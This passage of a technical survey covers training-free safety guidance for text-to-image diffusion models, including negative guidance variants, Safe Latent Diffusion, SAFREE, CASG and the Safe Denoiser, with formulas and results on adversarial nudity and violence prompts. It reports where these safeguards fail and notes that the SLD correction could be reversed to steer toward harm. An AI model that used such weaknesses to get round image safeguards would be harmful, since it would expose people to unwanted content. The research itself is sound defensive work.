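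They tested DNG by removing one class at a time from a general model of small photographs, using a second model trained only on that class. For all four classes tested, DNG gave better FIDs and a more even mix of the other classes than constant guidance did when few forbidden images remained. With Stable Diffusion they tried only five prompts. One asked for an English breakfast, and DNG removed the egg when the negative prompt was "egg". When the negative prompt was a view of a skyline, DNG left the breakfast almost unchanged, while ordinary negative prompting altered a teacup. The prompts were harmless, and they did not use a classifier to check that the named objects had gone, so the Stable Diffusion test measured side effects more than safety.

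### Replacing the odds with a threshold

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, tested their own adaptation of DNG on adversarial prompts for nudity. At first the guidance did very little, because "everything except nudity" has no clear boundaries and the estimate of p stayed low. Multiplying the guidance strength by ten didn't help, and the attack success rate on one set of prompts rose from 52 to 64 percent. Amplifying the evidence that feeds into p did help, but harmless images often came out blurred or oversaturated. Capping the strength limited that damage but allowed more nudity. When they lowered the cap from 100 to 50, the attack success rate on another set of prompts rose from 14 to 39 percent.

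Their alternative, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), replaces the probability with a score that involves no division by 1 − p. At each step the sampler computes three noise predictions, for the user's prompt, the unwanted concept and a blank prompt, and from them the concept's presence:

presence = ‖prompt − blank‖² − ‖prompt − unwanted‖²

This value is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the unwanted concept than to the blank prompt. The sampler keeps a weighted total of this value over the steps so far. The current step gets a weight of k/2, where k is a setting, because it also serves as a forecast of the finished image.

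The operator chooses a threshold τ. As long as the total is at or below τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Above τ, it makes the smallest change that brings the total back to the threshold. The squared length of the prompt's prediction cancels out of the presence formula, which makes the total linear in that prediction and gives the change an exact solution:

new prediction = prediction with prompt − s × Δ, where s = (total − τ) / (k‖Δ‖²)

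and Δ is the unwanted prediction minus the blank one. An error in the total now changes the strength only in proportion. The correction can still become large if the unwanted and blank predictions nearly coincide, because the formula divides by the distance between them. In their main test Choi and colleagues also multiplied s by 1.8, having found that a stronger push resisted attacks better.

The table shows their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns give attack success rates, in percent, on three public sets of adversarial prompts. FID here compares the images with those of the unprotected model on the same kind of harmless captions, so it measures how much the safeguard changes images it should leave alone.

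| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | 31.10 | – | 3.2 |
| Negative prompt | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 30.49 | 51.7 | 3.2 |
| DNG | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 30.79 | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| CRG | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 30.85 | 36.1 | 4.8 |

CRG looks much better than a plain negative prompt on every measure except time. But Choi and colleagues chose the seven terms in their negative prompt by scoring candidate words on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the three test sets. In a fairer test with eight keywords that the chatbot Grok suggested, attacks succeeded against CRG 5.3 percent of the time on P4D and 27.1 percent on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 24.5 and 22.9 percent against DNG.

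The threshold also brings back the usual tradeoff between safety and image fidelity. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 21 to 8 percent, but FID worsened from 31 to 52, about as much disturbance as a plain negative prompt causes. The settings don't carry over between models. Stable Diffusion 3 needed k = 1,024, while version 1.4 needed 16.

Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. When CRG used a negative prompt listing blood, guns and wounds, 25 to 30 percent of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 63 to 76 percent under ordinary negative prompting. When CRG was set up for nudity alone, 87 to 91 percent of the violent prompts succeeded. Running both versions together reduced that to 22 to 26 percent and raised the time per image to 6.4 seconds. All the attack prompts came from existing collections, and Choi and colleagues warn that prompts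 adapted to their method might succeed.

### Other ways to control the push

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ContrastiveCFG*, criticise the odds for a different reason. Concepts in text prompts overlap, so p can be well below 1 even for an image that clearly shows the unwanted one, and DNG then lets the image through. Their method, Contrastive CFG, drops p and multiplies the push by

2e^(−ad) / (1 + e^(−ad))

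where d is the squared distance between the unwanted and blank predictions and a is a constant. The factor is 1 when the predictions coincide, 0.54 at ad = 1 and 0.09 at ad = 3. The push therefore fades as the image moves away from the concept, and the factor can never raise it above the strength that the operator chose.

In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the blow-up in flow-based models. Their strength is αr / (1 + α − αr), where r is the density of the unwanted distribution divided by that of the wanted one. With α = 1, the strength is 1 at r = 1, 19 at r = 1.9 and infinite at r = 2. They prove, under some smoothness assumptions, that samples practically never cross the barrier where the strength becomes infinite if the calculation is exact. The proof doesn't cover real samplers, which take steps of finite size and may need a cap on the strength.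 For a nudity test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, they trained two small add-ons, one on safe images and one on unsafe ones. The attack success rate fell from 15.2 to 6.3 percent.

*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) adds resampling, much as the Feynman-Kac correctors do, but it also trains a small classifier during sampling to help select which images to keep. More computation brings the results closer to the intended distribution.

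### Models that need only a few steps

All these methods assume a sampler that takes many steps. Many newer models, such as Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, need only one to eight because their developers trained them to imitate slower models, a process called distillation.

In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) explain why ordinary negative prompts fail on such models. Distilled models usually run without classifier-free guidance, making a single prediction per step, and adding guidance oversaturates the colours. The predictions for the positive and negative prompts can also diverge so far that subtracting one from the other no longer cancels anything. When Guo and Du asked the Turbo model for a Canadian winter landscape in four steps, with "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake remained and the trees were garish. The delay that Ban and colleagues measured probably makes this worse.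 If the steps are evenly spaced, the fifth of 30 falls within the first step of a four-step model, so the object may already have taken shape before the negative prompt can act on it.

Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip (VSF), moves the subtraction inside the network, to the attention layers that connect words with patches of the image. Each word has a key, which determines how well it matches a patch, and a value, which is the information that the patch receives. A patch takes in an average of the values, weighted by how well the keys match. VSF adds the words of the negative prompt to the same list and reverses the sign of their values. Their keys stay as they were, so a patch that begins to look like a lake still matches "lake", but now receives the opposite of the usual information. The output for a patch is

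W × Z₊ − α(1 − W) × Z₋

where W is the share of the patch's attention that goes to the wanted prompt, Z₊ and Z₋ are the averages for the two prompts, and α sets the strength. With α = 3, a patch that gives the negative words 10 percent of its attention receives 0.9 Z₊ − 0.3 Z₋. At 50 percent it receives 0.5 Z₊ − 1.5 Z₋. The strength thus adjusts itself for every patch, layer and step, without an estimate of p. Reversing the whole text embedding before it enters the network had almost no effect, probably because that reverses the keys as well.

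Guo and Du tested VSF on 200 difficult pairs of prompts, many for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. They used a language model to judge the images. At its strong setting, VSF left out the unwanted part in 54.5 percent of images. The best earlier method for few-step models, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the attention output, left it out in 38 percent, and an ordinary negative prompt in a 28-step model did so in 30 percent. With no negative prompt, the part was missing in 19.5 percent. At VSF's strong setting, the share of images that matched the rest of the prompt fell from 99 to 87 percent. A gentler setting left out the unwanted part in 42 percent of images and matched the rest of the prompt in 98 percent. VSF takes about three seconds per image. Guo and Du did not test it on prompts written to elicit harmful content.

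*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) points out that VSF and earlier attention methods can damage the wanted content before the unwanted content is gone. They subtract the whole negative signal, including the part that overlaps with the wanted one, as "naked woman" overlaps with "woman". The paper's method subtracts only the part of the negative signal at right angles to the directions of the wanted prompt.

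## Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE: steering away from listed harms

A negative prompt takes up the text box that users need for their own exclusions, and it often alters harmless pictures. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to avoid both problems. Their method, SLD, leaves the user's prompts alone and adds a third noise prediction for a fixed list of harms. It then checks each number in the prediction and corrects only some. The default list has 20 entries, including hate, suicide, nudity, blood, drug use, theft and weapons.

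### How SLD changes the prediction

At every denoising step, the network predicts the noise three times from the same noisy image: without a prompt (blank), with the user's prompt (prompt) and with the list of harms (harm). SLD combines them as

guided prediction = blank + w × (prompt − blank − γ)

where w is the usual guidance strength and γ is the safety correction:

γ = μ × (harm − blank) + m × ν

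The program does this separately for each element, meaning each single number in the prediction. The factor μ switches the correction on or off:

μ = min(1, s × |prompt − harm|) if prompt − harm < λ, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the safety strength and λ is a threshold. (The paper's equation has a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a cap at 1.) The last term, m × ν, is momentum. ν is a running average of earlier corrections, which the program updates at each step:

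new ν = β × ν + (1 − β) × γ

Elements that SLD keeps pushing in the same direction therefore get a larger push.

The table shows the calculation for three elements at the weakest preset, with s = 200, λ = 0 and no momentum. The guidance strength is 7.5 and the blank prediction is 0.

| Prompt | Harm | μ | γ | Result without SLD | Result with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.500 | −0.750 |
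| 0.298 | 0.300 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 2.235 | 1.335 |
| −0.200 | −0.300 | 0 | 0 | −1.500 | −1.500 |

In the first row, the prompt and the harms push the element the same way, and SLD reverses the push. In the second row, the correction is weaker even though the prompt matches the harms almost exactly, because μ shrinks as the two predictions come together. A prompt identical to the harm list would get no correction. The third row is the first with every sign reversed, but SLD does not correct it because the test uses a signed difference.

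Stronger presets mostly remove these quirks. In the strongest preset, λ is 1, which is larger than nearly all differences between two predictions for the same noisy image, and μ reaches its cap once the predictions differ by 0.0002. Apart from momentum, the formula is then close to blank + w × (prompt − harm), which is Composable Diffusion's NOT operator.

SLD also has a warm-up of δ steps, during which it computes corrections and builds up the momentum ν but leaves the prediction unchanged. The picture's rough layout forms in these steps, so a long warm-up limits SLD to changing details. Momentum helps SLD remove harmful content that took shape during the warm-up and fills much of the picture. Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets, meant for about 50 denoising steps.

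| Preset | Warm-up δ | Strength s | Threshold λ | Momentum m | β | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | – | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18.3 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18.8 |

The weak preset usually removes light blood splatter but not severe injuries. On nude figures, the medium preset tends to add a bikini, and the two stronger presets tend to add something closer to a dress.

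FID worsened steadily as SLD's strength increased, while the match between image and prompt barely changed. Paid human judges considered SLD's image at least as good as the original in 62 to 64 percent of their ratings. That figure counts ties in SLD's favour, so it does not by itself show the slight preference for SLD that the paper reports.

SLD soon became available in standard software. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a popular image-generation library, shows users how to read and edit the harm list. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of the code for another platform, runs the three predictions as one batch to save time.

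### The I2P test set

To measure the effect, Schramowski and colleagues built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that researchers still use. They chose 26 search terms in seven categories of harm. For each term, they collected the prompts behind up to 250 images on Lexica, a website of images made with Stable Diffusion. Lexica matches search terms to the images rather than to the wording of the prompts, so many I2P prompts contain nothing offensive. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5 percent of the prompts as toxic, and a filter that looks for bad words would miss most of the set.

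The original tests used ten images per prompt, generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image counted as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. NudeNet counted only exposed genitals, and Q16 is a classifier trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate images in these tests, including results for a plain negative prompt made from the same harm list.

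| Category | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
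| All | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

Only the two strongest presets clearly beat the negative prompt. The medium preset about equals it, and the weak one does much worse. How much harm remains under Max is unclear, because Q16 flags harmless images about as often as it flagged images made with that preset. Individual prompts can also do much worse than the average. Someone who tried 25 prompts without a safeguard could expect at least one to produce 96 percent inappropriate images. Under Max, that figure was still 60 percent, though Q16's false alarms inflate it.

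Another experiment used the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries. Without a safeguard, 35 percent of the images showed nudity on average, and for Japan more than 75 percent did. The strong preset cut the average to 9 percent and Japan's share to 12 percent. Countries whose images showed more nudity without SLD still tended to show more with it (a correlation of 0.52), so SLD reduced the bias but did not remove it.

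SLD also helped when training data had already been filtered. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, yet 29 percent of the images it generated for the sexual I2P prompts were inappropriate. SLD's Max setting reduced this to 5 percent. But subtraction relies on what the network has learned about harmful content, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all harmful material from training data. They also point out that anyone could reverse the correction to steer towards harm.

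### SAFREE: editing the prompt's embedding

SLD corrects the diffusion network's predictions, while *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the text embedding before it reaches the network. The embedding is the text encoder's output, a list of vectors with one for each word or word fragment.

The operator first writes a few phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography". Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix C, and all weighted sums of these columns make up the unsafe subspace. The matrix

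P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector v onto this subspace, and v − Pv is the part of v that lies outside it.

SAFREE then looks for the words that pull the prompt towards the subspace. It drops one word at a time, averages the vectors of the remaining words, and measures the length of the part of the result outside the subspace. SAFREE flags a word if dropping it gives a length more than 1 percent greater than the average length from dropping each of the other words.

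Suppose vectors have two coordinates, and the first is the unsafe direction. A prompt contains "woman" (0.3, 0.9), "nude" (0.9, 0.2) and "beach" (0, 1). Removing "nude" leaves an average of (0.15, 0.95), so the part outside the unsafe direction has length 0.95. Removing "woman" instead gives 0.60, and removing "beach" gives 0.55. SAFREE therefore flags only "nude" and changes its vector to (0, 0.2).

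In real embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates, a second projection then moves the edited vector back into the space spanned by the averages from the word-dropping step. This keeps the vector compatible with the rest of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues prefer this to deleting the word, because deletion can garble the sentence and spoil the image. Because the second projection comes last, it can bring back some of the unsafe part.

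The test compares each word only with the other words in the same prompt. If the harm is spread evenly across a prompt, no word stands out, so SAFREE may flag nothing. A harmless prompt can also contain a word that exceeds the average by 1 percent.

To limit side effects, SAFREE uses the edited prompt only up to step t′ and then returns to the original:

t′ = 10 × sigmoid(1 − similarity)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The similarity is the cosine between the original and projected embeddings. If the projection changes nothing, the similarity is 1 and t′ is 5. If the embeddings are at right angles, the similarity is 0 and t′ rounds to 7. The number of protected steps therefore varies little between a harmless prompt and a harmful one.

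A further stage of SAFREE separates the image features inside the network by frequency, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and weakens the features tied to the flagged words. Yoon and colleagues also applied SAFREE to Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and two video models.

Test results differ on whether SAFREE or SLD does less damage to harmless images. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured an FID of 23.2 without a safeguard, 24.3 with SLD and 28.4 with SAFREE, with both methods set up to remove nudity. *When Safety Collides* found the opposite order, with 43.8 for SAFREE and 52.1 for SLD, but it used SLD's Max preset and the full list of harms. The two methods take about the same time. Na and colleagues generated a batch of four images in 15.8 seconds without a safeguard and in about 23 seconds with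 either method.

SAFREE edits the embedding without using the image. Na and colleagues' own method repeatedly estimates the finished image during sampling, scores its safety, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score. Its FID was 22.0, slightly better than the unprotected model's, but it needed 45 gigabytes of memory, or 23 with half-precision arithmetic, compared with 14 for SAFREE.

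### When several harms share one list

SLD and SAFREE usually run with one long list of harms, on the assumption that a longer list protects against more harms. *When Safety Collides* tested this with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. NudeNet checked the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16 checked those from the violent ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful images for different lists.

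| Harms on the list | SLD, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts | SAFREE, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2 | 52.8 | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | 68.8 | 22.0 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | 72.6 | 41.0 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | 41.0 | 31.0 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 26.6 |

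SLD almost eliminated nudity when its list contained only sexual content, but nearly half the images still showed nudity when the list contained all seven categories. When the list contained only hate, nudity was slightly more common than with no safeguard. The long list weakened SLD's suppression of violence less, perhaps because violence overlaps with several of the other categories.

*When Safety Collides* attributes this to conflicting directions. Each category's direction is the prediction for that category minus the prediction for the user's prompt. Some of these directions oppose each other, and their relationships change from step to step. The paper measured how much of each category's direction remained in the combined direction and found little of the sexual category's.

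Cancellation may not be the only cause, since SLD gives the network all the words as a single prompt and the text encoder may dilute each word in a long list. The wording also matters. A list of 42 specific terms for the seven categories left 25.8 percent of the images from sexual prompts harmful, about half as many as the default list. On Stable Diffusion 3, using all seven categories instead of only the matching one raised the share of harmful images by less, from 7.8 to 18.2 percent.

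The remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), keeps the categories separate and uses only one at each step. For SLD, it computes the direction of the user's prompt (prompt − blank) and of each category (harm − blank). It then applies SLD with only the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's. For SAFREE, it picks the category whose subspace contains the largest share of the prompt's embedding. The table gives the percentage of harmful images on I2P and three other sets of harmful prompts.

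| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SLD (Max) | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

The gain on I2P came mostly from sexual content, where harmful images fell by 61 percent relative to SLD alone, compared with 1 percent for harassment. FID and CLIP scores hardly changed.

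On T2VSafetyBench, much of the improvement did not require CASG. Replacing the default harm words with synonyms cut plain SLD's figure from 25.2 to 14.8 percent, and adding CASG then lowered it only to 10.6 percent, so an operator who has already tuned the list carefully has less to gain from CASG. CASG also slows SLD because each category needs its own prediction at every step. With seven categories, an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0. CASG added negligible time to SAFREE.

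Choosing the category once, before sampling, worked less well. When GPT-4o classified each prompt and SLD used the matching list, 20.1 percent of the images on Unsafe Diffusion were harmful, more than with the full list. *When Safety Collides* attributes this to ambiguous prompts and to the category staying fixed as the image develops. CASG can switch categories between steps, but it corrects for only one at a time, even when an image contains both nudity and blood.

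### A learned policy for the strength

SLD uses the same settings for every image, even when it has the right category. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a small network, called a policy, to choose the steering strength while the image forms, and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

Every fifth step out of 50, the policy receives summary statistics of the noisy image and the noise prediction, along with a score for how unsafe the estimated clean image looks. It outputs a strength a between 0 and 1, and the sampler computes

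new prediction = guided prediction − κ × a × d

where κ is a fixed scale and d is the unsafe direction. For each element, d is zero unless the prompt and the unsafe concept push the same way and the unsafe push is at least 0.05. Otherwise it takes the smaller of the two pushes. With the numbers from the SLD example, a prompt push of 0.2 and a harm push of 0.3 give d = 0.2, and reversing both signs gives −0.2. This test treats the two signs alike, unlike SLD's.

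The policy learns by trial and error. Its reward rises when the unsafe score drops and falls when it intervenes strongly or moves far from the original path. A final reward depends on the finished image's safety, visual appeal and match to the prompt. Han and Lee trained it on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 harmless captions, then tested it on 647 other I2P prompts.

With the policy, 21 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were inappropriate, compared with 21 percent for SAFREE and 23 percent for SLD-Max. SLD-Max may have done worse here than in its original test because Han and Lee used different detectors from Schramowski and colleagues. The policy's result is modest for a method trained on prompts from the same collection. On adversarial versions of the prompts, it did somewhat better than both SAFREE and SLD-Max.

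The clearer benefit was image quality. FID was 15.8 with the policy, 17.1 with SAFREE and 18.8 with SLD-Max, compared with 14.4 without a safeguard. Fixing the strength at 0.5 instead of letting the policy choose it raised FID to 17.2 and made the worst cases less safe. Removing the element-wise test raised FID to 17.8.

### Correcting only part of the picture

SLD can change a whole scene even when the unsafe content fills only a small part of it, such as a nude figure in a landscape. *Detect and Guide* (2025) limits SLD's correction to the regions that the network's attention maps link to the unsafe concept. It uses three labelled images to set up each concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* goes further by splitting each harm into smaller families and giving each family a safe replacement.

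In this method, EBSG, sexual content includes families such as "naked body" and "sexual acts". Each family has unsafe keywords, example images and safe keywords, such as "clothed person". The method makes three decisions during sampling:

- **When:** it compares the directions of the prompt and the broad harm, using the same cosine similarity as CASG. Once this passes a threshold, guidance stays on.
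- **Where:** attention maps for the keywords and example images show which parts of the picture match each family. Each part goes to the family that matches it best.
- **How:** within each part, it adds a multiple of (safe − harm), where both are noise predictions for that family.

The third step pushes the picture away from the harm and towards a specific alternative. The example images help only to find the unsafe regions, while the steering uses the text.

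The paper tested EBSG on the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each I2P category. A vision-language model sorted the images into four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and irrelevant to the prompt. The last group catches ruined images that NudeNet or Q16 would not flag. The table gives the average percentage of images that the model rated safe or partly unsafe.

| Method | Guarding against one category | Guarding against all seven |
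|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| SLD (Max) | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| SAFREE | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| EBSG | 73.6 | 73.1 |

SAFREE lost protection when it had to cover all seven harms, as *When Safety Collides* would predict, but SLD's average score rose. SLD's scores fell for sexual content (from 86.7 to 78.3) and violence (from 68.3 to 61.7) but rose sharply for self-harm and harassment, for which the single-category lists had done worse than no safeguard. A longer list can therefore help when the list for a single harm works poorly.

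EBSG also changed harmless images less. Its FID against the unprotected model's images was 6.3, compared with 9.0 for SAFREE and 18.5 for SLD-Max. Each part of the design contributed to safety. The average fell from 73.6 to 67.6 percent when the method merged the families into one direction, to 65.0 without the example images, and to 63.8 when guidance ran at every step.

The scores depend on the vision-language model, whose ratings matched human judgments on 83 percent of images overall but only 70 percent of those for harassment. Partly unsafe images also count as successes. Even so, fewer than half of the images for illegal activity passed when EBSG guarded against that category alone. Each new harm needs its own keywords, safe replacements and settings, so someone still has to anticipate which harmful images the model might produce.

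## Safe Denoiser: steering away from unsafe examples

The Safe Denoiser, described in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), takes a set of images to avoid and pushes each new image away from them during sampling. Using images helps when nobody can name what should stay out, because a list of unwanted words is then little help. For example, given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt names neither painter nor painting. With four versions of *The Scream* as the set to avoid, the model still drew Barbie but no longer copied Munch's style.

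### An exact formula

An ideal denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy image xₜ. Suppose every clean image is either safe or unsafe, and let p be the probability that xₜ came from an unsafe one. The ordinary average then splits in two:

ordinary = (1 − p) × safe + p × unsafe

Here "safe" is the average over the safe images alone, and "unsafe" is the average over the unsafe ones. Solving for the safe average gives

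safe = ordinary + β × (ordinary − unsafe), where β = p / (1 − p)

β is the odds that the noisy image comes from unsafe data, which Koulischer and colleagues estimate for a negative prompt.

Suppose a pixel has a safe average of 0 and an unsafe average of 1, and p is 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.2 and β is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.2 − 1) = 0, which is the safe average. Half the correct β would give 0.1, and twice the correct β would give −0.2. In a two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues found that some samples still landed in the unsafe region at half strength, while at double strength the samples also avoided the safe region around it.

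A sampler using the exact safe average and small enough steps would draw only from the safe part of the data, so unsafe images would have zero probability. The subtractive NOT formula leaves an unwanted image some probability whenever the model assigns a probability below 1 to the image showing the concept. The Safe Denoiser's formula avoids this by assuming that the exact boundary between safe and unsafe images is already known.

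### Where the approximations enter

The diffusion network supplies the ordinary average, but the sampler has to estimate the other two quantities. For the unsafe average, Kim and colleagues use a weighted average of N stored images y₁, …, y_N, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖xₜ − α yₙ‖² / 2σ²)

The weight is larger for stored images that are more likely to become xₜ when noise is added. For example, suppose α = 0.8, σ = 0.6, a noisy pixel is 0.5, and the two stored images have pixel values of 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.56 and 0.44, so the estimated unsafe average is 0.56. The true average would cover every unsafe image the model could produce, while the stored set has a few hundred or a few thousand.

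The odds are harder to estimate because 1 − p depends on how well xₜ fits the safe data, and computing that would mean comparing xₜ with billions of training images at every step. Kim and colleagues replace the safe-data term with a hand-chosen constant η and multiply it by the average closeness of xₜ to the stored images. An image that resembles both the unsafe examples and many safe pictures therefore gets the same push as one that resembles only the unsafe examples.

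The code departs further from the formula. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) explains that the code compares the stored images with the estimated clean image instead of the noisy one, using a bell curve of fixed width. For text-to-image models, the code applies the push only in roughly the first fifth of the process, because a mixture of stored images disturbs fine detail later. It skips the push when β is below a threshold.

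Another limitation is that, in classifier-free guidance, the Safe Denoiser corrects only the estimate made without a prompt. The guidance term added to that estimate still pushes the result towards the content described in the prompt, so even a perfect safe estimate would not make the guided result safe. This is a good reason to pair the Safe Denoiser with SLD or SAFREE, which weaken the unsafe part of the prompt.

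### Results on unsafe content

For nudity, the unsafe examples were 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts and that NudeNet scored above 0.6. The table gives attack success rates in percent on three sets of adversarial prompts, and FID and CLIP scores on harmless captions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
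| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with Safe Denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

SLD improved most on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts elicit nudity without explicit words. On those prompts, the Safe Denoiser alone had a success rate of 63.3 percent, close to SAFREE's. Image quality dropped only slightly. Generating an image took 4.22 seconds with SAFREE alone, 4.24 with 515 examples added and 4.29 with 3,000.

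These tests favour the method because the examples came from the model under test, and the same detector, with the same threshold, selected the examples and scored the results. Ring-A-Bell also has only 79 prompts, so the drop from 27.8 to 12.7 percent is a difference of 12 images. On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack success rate on that set was 30.4 percent without a safeguard, 27.8 with SAFREE and 20.3 with the Safe Denoiser.

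The Safe Denoiser was less effective against broader categories of harm. Kim and colleagues used 3,000 images from all seven I2P categories as unsafe examples and tested 10,000 prompts from another collection, CoPro. The average probability that an image was inappropriate, according to the Q16 classifier, fell from 22.3 to 18.7 percent. Self-harm accounted for much of this drop, falling from 31.9 to 20.9 percent, while hate fell only from 15.4 to 14.8 percent. Adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average from 15.3 to 14.4 percent but raised the figure for illegal activity from 14.4 to 16.1 percent.

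### Results on data to be forgotten

Kim and colleagues also tried using the method to stop a model from generating one class of images. They used photographs of Chihuahuas as the examples to steer away from, with a model that can generate any of 1,000 ImageNet classes. When prompted for a Chihuahua, the model produced a recognisable one 68 percent of the time without the method and never with it. But accuracy on the other 999 classes also fell, from 76 to 14 percent.

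In a test on faces, with 1,000 photographs of women as the examples to avoid, the share of women among the generated faces fell only from 64.0 to 55.6 percent. The only demonstration on private data used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could reproduce a training photograph of a named woman almost exactly. With ten photographs of her from the internet as examples to avoid, the model generated a different picture with similar hair and clothes.

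### Shields and softer repulsion

*Shielded Diffusion* (Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a simpler kind of repulsion, called SPELL. It places a sphere, or shield, of radius r around each protected image. SPELL changes the estimated clean image only if it falls inside a shield. If the estimate is at a distance d from the shield's centre, SPELL moves it straight outwards by r − d, to the surface.

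This guarantees that the corrected estimate lies outside every shield only if the shields don't overlap. If two shields overlap, their pushes cancel midway between the two protected images. Kirchhof and colleagues also measure distance between the compressed codes of images, which reflects similarity in colour and layout rather than meaning. A shield around one violent photograph may therefore fail to exclude another with a different composition.

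Shields are better suited to preventing copies. Kirchhof and colleagues protected all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and generated 50,000 new ones. Without SPELL, 7.60 percent of the new images fell inside a shield, and many of these were near-copies. SPELL with a quick search for nearby protected images cut this to 1.08 percent but raised the time per image from 2.43 to 4.63 seconds. A more thorough search cut it to 0.16 percent but took 13.54 seconds per image. Precision, a measure of how realistic the images are, fell from 0.792 to 0.768. Recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images the model covers, fell from 0.242 to 0.160, partly because some of the real images used for comparison lie inside the shields.

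Safety-Guided Flow replaces the hard edge with a gradual one. It measures how far the clean estimate is from the example set using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between sets of points, and moves the estimate in the direction that increases this distance. For a single example at distance d, the push is proportional to

(2d / σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the range. The table compares the two pushes for r = 2 and σ = 1.

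| Distance from the example | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

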